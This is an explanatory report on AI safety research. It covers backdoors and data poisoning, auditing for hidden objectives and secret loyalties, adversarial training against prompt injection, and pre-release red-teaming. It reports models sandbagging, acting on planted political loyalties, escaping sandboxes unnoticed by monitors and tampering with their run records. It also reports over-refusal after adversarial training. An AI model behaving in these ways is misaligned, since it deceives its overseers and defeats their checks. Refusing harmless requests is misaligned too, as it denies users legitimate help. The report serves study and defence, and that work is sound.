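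Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, in deep networks. The key lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that gets almost the same output. The network's first layer has to be a fixed random table that compresses n input numbers into m. If β measures how far the later layers can stretch differences, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

difference between backdoored and honest models ≈ √(m/n)

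advantage of the key holder ≈ 2^(n/m) / (β × √(nm))

Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. The difference between the two kinds of model is then 0.1, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could tell which kind a model was at most 55% of the time, against 50% by guessing. The key holder's advantage is about 10^27 divided by β. This result is very strong, but it applies to a network that few people would build, since commercial language models don't start with a frozen random layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the 2022 method to modern image classifiers. On one dataset, its backdoor made the classifier label ships as trucks 93% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94% to 91%.

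*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) points the other way for attackers who can only poison data, by choosing how examples with and without the trigger are labelled. Such an attacker needs ordinary training to teach the model which inputs count as triggers. If training can learn that rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor won't work because the model won't learn it either.

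In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. Neither did better than chance when the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers, so insiders may still be able to hide a backdoor in ways that someone planting web pages cannot. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. Someone searching an unfamiliar model has none, so the result is more useful after an incident than before one.

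Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't require finding the backdoor. In one, someone other than the trainer supplies the random numbers, with proof that the trainer used them. Choi and colleagues' method for checking training runs does something similar by deriving the starting weights from a hash of the dataset. Another defence is to add random noise to each input to try to disrupt the attacker's small changes, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are.

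### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group hides something in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. Asking the model directly did not work, but sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret, were among the tools that helped.

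Auditors did much worse in the next large game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. A team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as excessive double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

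An auditing team of similar size had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

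Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But this may be enough for a developer who only needs to know what a model can do, not whether it underperformed on purpose.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced human auditors with an AI agent so that the audit could be repeated many times. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

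| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

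The tools that read or changed the models' internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, which seems to conflict with Marks and colleagues' result. This is partly because the agent often made poor use of some tools that had revealed the behaviour quite clearly in separate tests. It used them too little, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't guess the behaviour correctly from what it saw. Skilled people with the same tools might do better.

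How the team had planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but brought only modest gains when they had learned it from example conversations. These gains mostly disappeared with the stronger form of training against confession. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether gains measured on implanted behaviours would carry over to ones that arise naturally.

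### Looking for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is probably harder to find than a backdoor with a fixed phrase, because there may be no phrase to recover. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with a limited form of secret loyalty. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. If a user showed extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

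The models acted on their hidden loyalty to a politician in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1% of matching conversations about other politicians. Auditors who could only send prompts tried five techniques, and none of them revealed the loyalty when the auditors didn't know which politician it favoured, even if they knew what kind of conversation would activate it. Automated audits did no better. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others stayed near zero.

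These auditors couldn't examine activations, so the study leaves open whether other methods would work. It does suggest that a developer should start with a list of possible beneficiaries, including its own executives, and test each one. The developer also has to run the same tests on models that nobody has tampered with, because when auditors supplied both the beneficiary's name and the activating condition, the untrained version of the smallest model also produced loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of audits.

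Looking at the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each dataset were. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, or about three conversations in a sample of 100, though less precisely than at higher shares. In Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, and a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly include none of them. Checking samples is therefore a reasonable way to protect fine-tuning data, but for pretraining the checking model would have to read practically everything.

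### What a search can establish

How much a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor depends heavily on which backdoors the search could have found. Suppose one in 100 models from some source contains a backdoor, and the Microsoft scanner misses 12% of them, as it did in the fixed-output tests, and raises no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance that a model is backdoored falls to about one in 800. If the scanner can't detect half of the backdoors at all because of their type, the chance falls only to about one in 180. An attacker who has read about the scanner will choose a type it can't detect, which brings the figure back towards one in 100. The search could be even less informative if the model notices it is being tested.

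A positive result can be much stronger evidence, depending on what the auditor has found. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from an unmodified Llama model that had been told not to deny having goals. The auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden quirk only 8% of the time, and usually reported an invented goal of keeping users engaged. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time. An auditor's description of a suspicious goal is a reason to investigate, but it is poor evidence of tampering by itself.

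Anyone with the model can test a working trigger as often as they like. If a meaningless phrase reliably makes a model write insecure code, somebody very probably planted that behaviour. But triggers can also arise by accident, as a researcher's name did in Grok 4, so the developer still has to find out where the behaviour came from. If it has kept its training data, it can now search those trillions of tokens for the phrase.

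## Adversarial training

A model from an untampered run may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them. Prompt injection mainly threatens agents, because they read other people's text while they have access to the user's files and accounts.

In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, pairs each one with the response the model should have given, and trains the model on those pairs. The developer then repeats the process on the updated model.

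Unlike data cleaning, which removes harmful examples from a dataset, adversarial training adds hostile inputs paired with the right responses. Red-team evaluation also searches for hostile inputs but doesn't update the model on them. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that automatically generated attacks can be used for training or for evaluation. Using the same attack for both gives misleading results, because a model trained on an attack will look safer than it is when tested on it.

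Filters are separate programs that screen what a model reads or does, and they leave its weights alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with and without them. With two layers of protective software, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Without them, 3.7% did. Only the 3.7% describes the model itself. (Zero in 129 is also compatible with a true rate of about 2%.)

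### The worst case inside the average

Ordinary training picks the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. L is the loss, E is the average over the data, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The developer picks the weights that minimize the average loss when the attacker picks, for each input, the change in S that raises the loss most.

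A classifier might multiply its two inputs by the weights 2 and −1, add the results, and answer +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. For the input (1, 1), whose correct label is +1, the total is 2 − 1 = 1. The answer is right as long as this total, called the margin, stays above zero.

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 does the most damage by lowering the first and raising the second. This gives (0.5, 1.5) and a total of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The total has fallen by 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5, so the answer flips.

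A training rule that corrects only mistakes would ignore the original point, because the classifier gets it right. Adversarial training uses the attacked point (0.5, 1.5) with the label +1. A simple correction is to add half of that point to the weights:

(2, −1) + 0.5 × (0.5, 1.5) = (2.25, −0.25)

The margin at (1, 1) is now 2. The worst attack removes 0.5 × (2.25 + 0.25) = 1.25 and leaves 0.75, so no allowed change flips the answer.

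Correcting the weights for one point can cause an error on another. Suppose the data also contains the point (1, 3) with the label −1. The old weights correctly gave 2 − 3 = −1, but the new ones give 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5, which is wrong. More training won't help, because no pair of weights classifies both points correctly under all changes of up to 0.5. The model needs one more adjustable number, a constant added to the total. With weights (0, −1) and a constant of 2, both points stay on the correct side by at least 0.5 despite these changes. Mądry and colleagues found something similar in real networks, which needed considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

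For images, they searched for the worst change by taking many small steps in the direction that raised the loss, returning to the allowed set after any step that left it. When they repeated this from 100,000 random starting points, the final losses were very similar, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the search gets close to the true worst case. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs.

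If the worst-case loss in the formula is small enough, no allowed change will fool the network. This guarantee covers only changes in S, so a network that resists slight changes to every pixel may still fail on a rotated picture.

### What changes with text

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can, so an attacker has to try out different wordings. This is much slower than using the gradient of the loss to choose each change.

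The set S of allowed changes also has no clear boundary for text. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewriting every sentence may leave it unchanged. Nobody has defined S in a way that covers what real attackers do, so a guarantee against them can't be stated precisely.

Adversarial training also needs a way to tell whether the model has failed. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 after small changes to its pixels, so the correct label is known in advance, but somebody has to read a chatbot's answer to decide whether it is harmful. Automatic rules make mistakes. One standard test counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,024 answers by hand and found that this rule had wrongly reported 67 successes, often because the word was part of a longer one, like "cat" in "indicate". They instead used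 nine verdicts from three language models and required all nine to agree. But a model acting as judge can also be fooled, and an automated attacker that learns to fool it will fill the training data with answers wrongly labelled as failures.

Successful prompt injections are easier to identify than most other harms because evaluators can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email. That may be one reason so much recent work concerns prompt injection.

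### People searching for failures

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research used human attackers in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their system was supposed to continue short stories without ever describing an injury to a character. One model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million weights rejected sentences that involved an injury. The team adversarially trained only the classifier, not the model that wrote the sentences.

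The team began with 166,210 labelled examples and added more in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples containing injuries that they intended the classifier to miss. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones to make 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far.

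Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to beat the original classifier and 26 minutes to beat the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. But adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary story text, where the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

Doubling an attacker's work is useful but falls far short of Redwood's original aim. Its retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), describes that aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. The researchers also found more blatant failures than the contractors had, because they tried different approaches, so a training set built from one group's attacks is limited by the approaches that group tends to try.

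### Automated attackers

Paying people for half an hour per example becomes expensive, so developers have moved towards programs that write attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) and its predecessors differ mainly in how the defender learns from each attack. *PIPETTE* lists four options: copying a correct response, preferring a correct response to a hijacked one, imitating a teacher model that saw the text without the injection, and earning a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

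*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The company's attack programs wrote thousands of successful prompt injections, and the team paired them with responses that carried on with the user's request. The team then ran new attacks on the trained model, trying to make it leak a passport number through an email tool that was in the training data or a calendar tool that was not.

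| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search over natural wording | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Attacker refined by feedback, natural wording | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Search over random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Nearly all attacks that looked like gibberish stopped working, but the best natural-language attack on the calendar worked almost as well as before.

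When the team reused 1,799 prompts containing injections written for Gemini 2.0, the injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it would have overestimated the model's robustness had it stopped at this easier test. Adding a written warning after the untrusted text cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already held the rate to 10.8% on the older model, which had no adversarial training, so most of the protection in that scenario came from the warning. The team suspects, however, that warnings suit simple tests like this one and would work less well in longer tasks.

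OpenAI runs a faster version of the loop for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The attacker tries each injection in a simulator and reads the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, before revising the attack. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new checkpoint against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

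More attacks don't necessarily make better training data. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment by the *PIPETTE* team, in which two attack programs targeted the same small model. One found 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three unfamiliar methods. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other on 11.

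Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection also did worse in two of the team's three other comparisons. This is probably because a program that finds one good trick keeps rewording it. Beutel and colleagues identified the same tension between diversity and effectiveness in 2024. *PIPETTE* gives its attacker an extra reward for a working technique it has not used before. Attackers who then revised their injections around 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against the models tested this way.

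### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the search over wordings by changing the model's activations directly. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts: h turns text into activations, and g turns activations into an answer. The min-max formula then becomes

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y) ]

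where ε limits the size of the change. Activations are continuous, so the attacker can follow the slope of the loss again, as with images. During training, the attacker pushes the activations towards a harmful answer while the developer adjusts the weights to keep the answer harmless.

Training a model against one change in its activations might protect it against many wordings of an attack. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so robustness learned there could last longer. This training might also help with hidden behaviour, since the developer doesn't need an example of the input that triggers it. But nobody knows which changes in the activations a real prompt could cause. Training misses real attacks if the limit on these changes is too tight, and wastes the model's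 capacity on states that no text would produce if the limit is too loose.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says it requires more than 150,000 examples and warns of severe losses in usefulness. The paper's alternative method trains on statements about personality instead of specific harms, and reaches comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation by updating fewer parameters.

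### Training attacker and defender together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares training an attacker or defender model against a fixed opponent with self-play, in which both models learn at once. An attacker can repeat whatever works against a fixed defender, and a defender can learn the patterns of a fixed attacker. The defender trained alone soon scored almost perfectly against its fixed attacks but then did poorly on unfamiliar ones. The self-play defender started worse but ended up more robust.

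OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trained against a varied group of defenders. The training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. The attacker earned rewards for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6.

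On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. But attackers can try repeatedly, and at that rate 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. In practice, the model is probably much more vulnerable in some situations than in others, which an average over all attempts can't show.

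GPT-5.6 had also been trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI tested them in new environments, which checks whether the training carries over to other tasks, but a different attacker would be a harder test.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, chose an attack method suited to each defence and gave it plenty of computation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

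The 12 defences included prompts, filters and hidden checks, as well as three that train the model. The attackers succeeded every time against two of these three, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. On a standard test of agents, the third, Meta-SecAlign, had let through 2% of attacks, but against these attackers it let through 96%. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared them with an automated search, the participants collectively always found a way through, while the search did so 69% of the time.

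The results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues didn't test them all in the same way. They also tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need to break it. A defence that fails after hundreds of tailored attempts may still stop someone who copies an old attack from the internet. But the results do show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is not evidence of robustness, and most of the defences had been considered robust on that basis.

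Nasr and colleagues write that the trained defences failed because the developers used weak or precomputed attacks, and they do not conclude that adversarial training is hopeless. In image recognition, only training that searches for new attacks as it runs, as Mądry and colleagues did, had given meaningful robustness.

### The developers' replies

Chen and colleagues, whose team includes people who built StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, accepted the result and looked for the causes. One was weak training attacks. The other was a part of the training objective that preserves a model's abilities by keeping it close to the original model. Meta-SecAlign made that comparison on text containing an injection, where the original model behaves badly, so it was partly training the model to stay vulnerable. *SecPO* uses a different target:

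target response to the injected text = original model's response to the clean text

The new model can then move away from the bad behaviour without penalty. For each training example, an attacker model also proposed 8 injections in each of 30 rounds, and training used the best of the 240.

Attackers had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 agent tasks. They succeeded on 63 tasks (78.8%) when the model was defended with Meta-SecAlign and on 7 (8.8%) when it was defended with *SecPO*. They succeeded on 81.3% when the model had no defence, so Meta-SecAlign, the older method, hardly helped. Chen and colleagues kept the test attacks separate from the one they trained on, which makes this better evidence than a test against the training attack. However, they chose and ran the test attacks themselves, and their main threat model excludes attackers who have the weights.

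The 8.8% result also complicates Nasr and colleagues' diagnosis. The model in that test, with 27 billion weights, learned from a fixed set of attacks that Chen and colleagues had generated earlier against a much smaller model, not from new attacks generated during its own training. The strength and variety of the attacks may therefore matter more than whether the developer generates them during the run, which would help developers who can't afford to do so.

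The large developers have mostly responded by automating the cycle of finding attacks and training against them, and by adding layers of defense. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which Nasr co-wrote, describes OpenAI's automated attacker. It outperformed human red-teamers in at least one test, breaking GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios compared with their 13%. Anthropic rewards Claude during reinforcement learning for refusing instructions hidden in simulated web pages. Its internal attacker still succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, and Anthropic considers even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

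None of these companies promises to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Google DeepMind calls adversarial training necessary but insufficient.

### Over-refusal, lost ability and computing power

Adversarial training can cause over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to resist attacks, and a model that sees many disguised attacks may start to treat anything unusual as an attack. In the 2025 self-play study, some versions of Llama 3.1 trained without private reasoning failed to comply with roughly half of the harmless requests. Letting the models reason privately before answering largely fixed this.

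The harm from over-refusal depends on whether the system can offer a substitute. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless story sentences, but readers didn't notice a loss of quality because the system wrote another sentence instead. A person whose medical question is refused gets no substitute. Agents can also over-refuse, by abandoning the user's whole task as soon as they see something suspicious. That stops the attack, but it also lets anyone who can plant suspicious text disable the agent.

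Several recent projects report no such loss. Chen and colleagues found roughly unchanged scores on nine tests of ability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also report no harm to general ability. *PIPETTE*'s hardened model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 64.95% against 61.86%. All of these projects dealt with prompt injection, where the right response is to ignore the injected instructions and finish the job, so they taught their models to keep working. The right response to a jailbreak is usually to refuse. This may explain much of the difference in results, and it would be premature to conclude from these projects that training against jailbreaks no longer reduces general ability.

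The inner search uses most of the computation. Chen and colleagues had 19,157 training examples, and 240 attempts at each makes about 4.6 million attacks, each of which the model had to answer and a judge had to score. Training a model with 8 billion weights this way took 18 hours on 16 chips, or 288 chip-hours, not counting queries to the commercial models that acted as attacker and judge. Reusing the finished attacks on the 27-billion-weight model took only 56 chip-hours.

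### A robust model can come from a corrupted run

Robustness describes how a model responds to hostile inputs, not whether anyone tampered with its training. All the broken defences could have come from training runs that nobody tampered with.

A corrupted run can also produce a robust model. Suppose an employee gives a model a secret loyalty and the developer then trains it against prompt injection. The model may become very good at ignoring injected instructions while still favouring the party it serves, because no attack in the training set tests that behaviour. The inner search can likewise miss a backdoor's trigger, as it did with the sleeper agents.

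The adversarial training loop also needs protection. Someone who tampers with the judge could make it miss one kind of attack. The training data is full of hostile text by design, which makes a poisoned example hard to detect with a filter that looks for suspicious content. A developer who downloads a ready-made set of attacks, such as the one Chen and colleagues released, saves a lot of computation but has to vet someone else's data.

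A strong attacker model's weights need protection too. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red, its attacker model, internal and separate from the models it releases. In one trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

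## Red-team evaluation before release

Red-team evaluation looks for a model's failures without training the model on them. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protection.

A red-team evaluation can test what the model can do when someone pushes it as hard as possible, whether its safeguards hold, or whether it misbehaves without being asked to. Each aim needs its own set-up.

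### Three questions, three set-ups

To find out what a model can do, testers give it good tools and plenty of attempts, and often switch the safeguards off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of how it tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, shows why testing without safeguards matters. Both products use the same weights, but Mythos goes to vetted partners, while Fable, the public version, has classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On tests such as developing exploits for software flaws, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. A developer that tested only Fable would badly underestimate what a thief could do with the weights, since the thief could run them without the classifiers.

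To test a model's safeguards, red-teamers must leave them on, as they will be for customers. Anthropic tested Fable 5's protections against hacking with its own red team, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a bug bounty and other outside testers. It concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult, though not impossible. This result depends heavily on how long the attackers had, because people on the internet may break a safeguard within a year even if experts could not break it in two weeks.

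In the third kind of test, testers have to give the model ordinary-looking work with an opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it does. If they tell it to get a result at any cost and it breaks a rule, they may only have measured obedience. Anthropic runs automated audits of this third kind. It also collects reports from people who use the model before release and examines the model's internal activity.

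Red-team results about what a model can do are easily confused with results about what it tends to do. For example, a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and one with that ability may never use it unasked.

### How Claude Mythos 5.2 was tested

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards on hacking and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone.

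METR (2026) examined an early snapshot of the model, using access over the internet and some information from Anthropic. It recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

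METR's summaries for two slightly earlier models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, also say that it had 10 business days to test each. METR could see Mythos 5.1's reasoning, and it based its judgement of that model mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR states that it did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy thresholds, though a reader who sees "tested by METR" on a system card could easily assume that it had done both.

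Anthropic's own tests normally use the final snapshot. That convention comes from the June card, and Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new card's introduction was essentially unchanged. The difference between an early and a final snapshot probably matters little for a broad judgement about research ability, but it matters more for detecting a bad habit that the model could pick up in the last weeks of training.

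In one biology exercise, teams of specialists used the model to work on a problem about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage group and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons.

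Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious weakness in the procedure. If the developer picks the tests, reads the results and has not said in advance what would count as failing, an outsider can't tell whether the model passed or the developer simply decided to release it. He also disputes Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not reach a threshold for automating AI research, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up such work inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3.

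Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes actions as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that when the model was placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Testing has led Anthropic to make changes before earlier launches. In June, it found that Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its website, and left further improvement to the training of later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports that in September the company gave its classifiers a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, although this blocked some harmless work. In both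 cases Anthropic addressed the problem without changing the model's weights, presumably because retraining takes longer and means testing again.

AISI also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. It could not test Mythos 5.1 before release because Anthropic declined to give it access, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, so a developer can avoid an outside test of a model it expects to do badly. Nothing suggests that Anthropic declined for that reason.

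### When the model suspects a test

In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. Another new model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

Anthropic's own measure is closer to tracking whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested than whether it considers that possibility. It uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test apparently shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results, in which 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5,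 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The essay's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that suspecting a test has on the model's behaviour, which is what readers most need to know. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of audit runs and suspects a test in 96% of them. If suspicion has no effect, the model should misbehave at a similar rate in real use, provided the tasks are similar. If it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining 4% of runs, and it misbehaves in 75% of those. This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the 3% rate alone can't rule it out.

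Researchers can try to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing its internal representation of being tested and comparing its behaviour with and without the suppression. Anthropic ran such experiments on Mythos 5 in June. The result depends on having found the right representation, and suppressing it may also have other effects on the model.

Testers would worry less about awareness if they could reliably see what a model was doing and why. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this monitorability and defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

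One of these is the need to think in writing. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. A model that can do this much without writing could also do a fair amount of planning that wouldn't appear in its written reasoning. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

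The institute also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's actual attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time:

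0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The 45% figure describes ability, while the 64% figure gives some evidence of willingness, at least in a test. The version tested had its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Monitoring therefore still works best when escaping is hard, and a developer can make it harder by building a better sandbox.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with records of their own runs. In those cases, the agents described the attempts openly in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully altered its reasoning record.

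### What a pass is worth

A failed test is fairly easy to interpret because evaluators saw the model misbehave, but a pass only gives an estimate of how often it would. Even if the model can't tell it is being tested, the number of runs limits how precise that estimate can be. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million real tasks. A model with that rate would get through all 1,000 runs without misbehaving about one time in 20.

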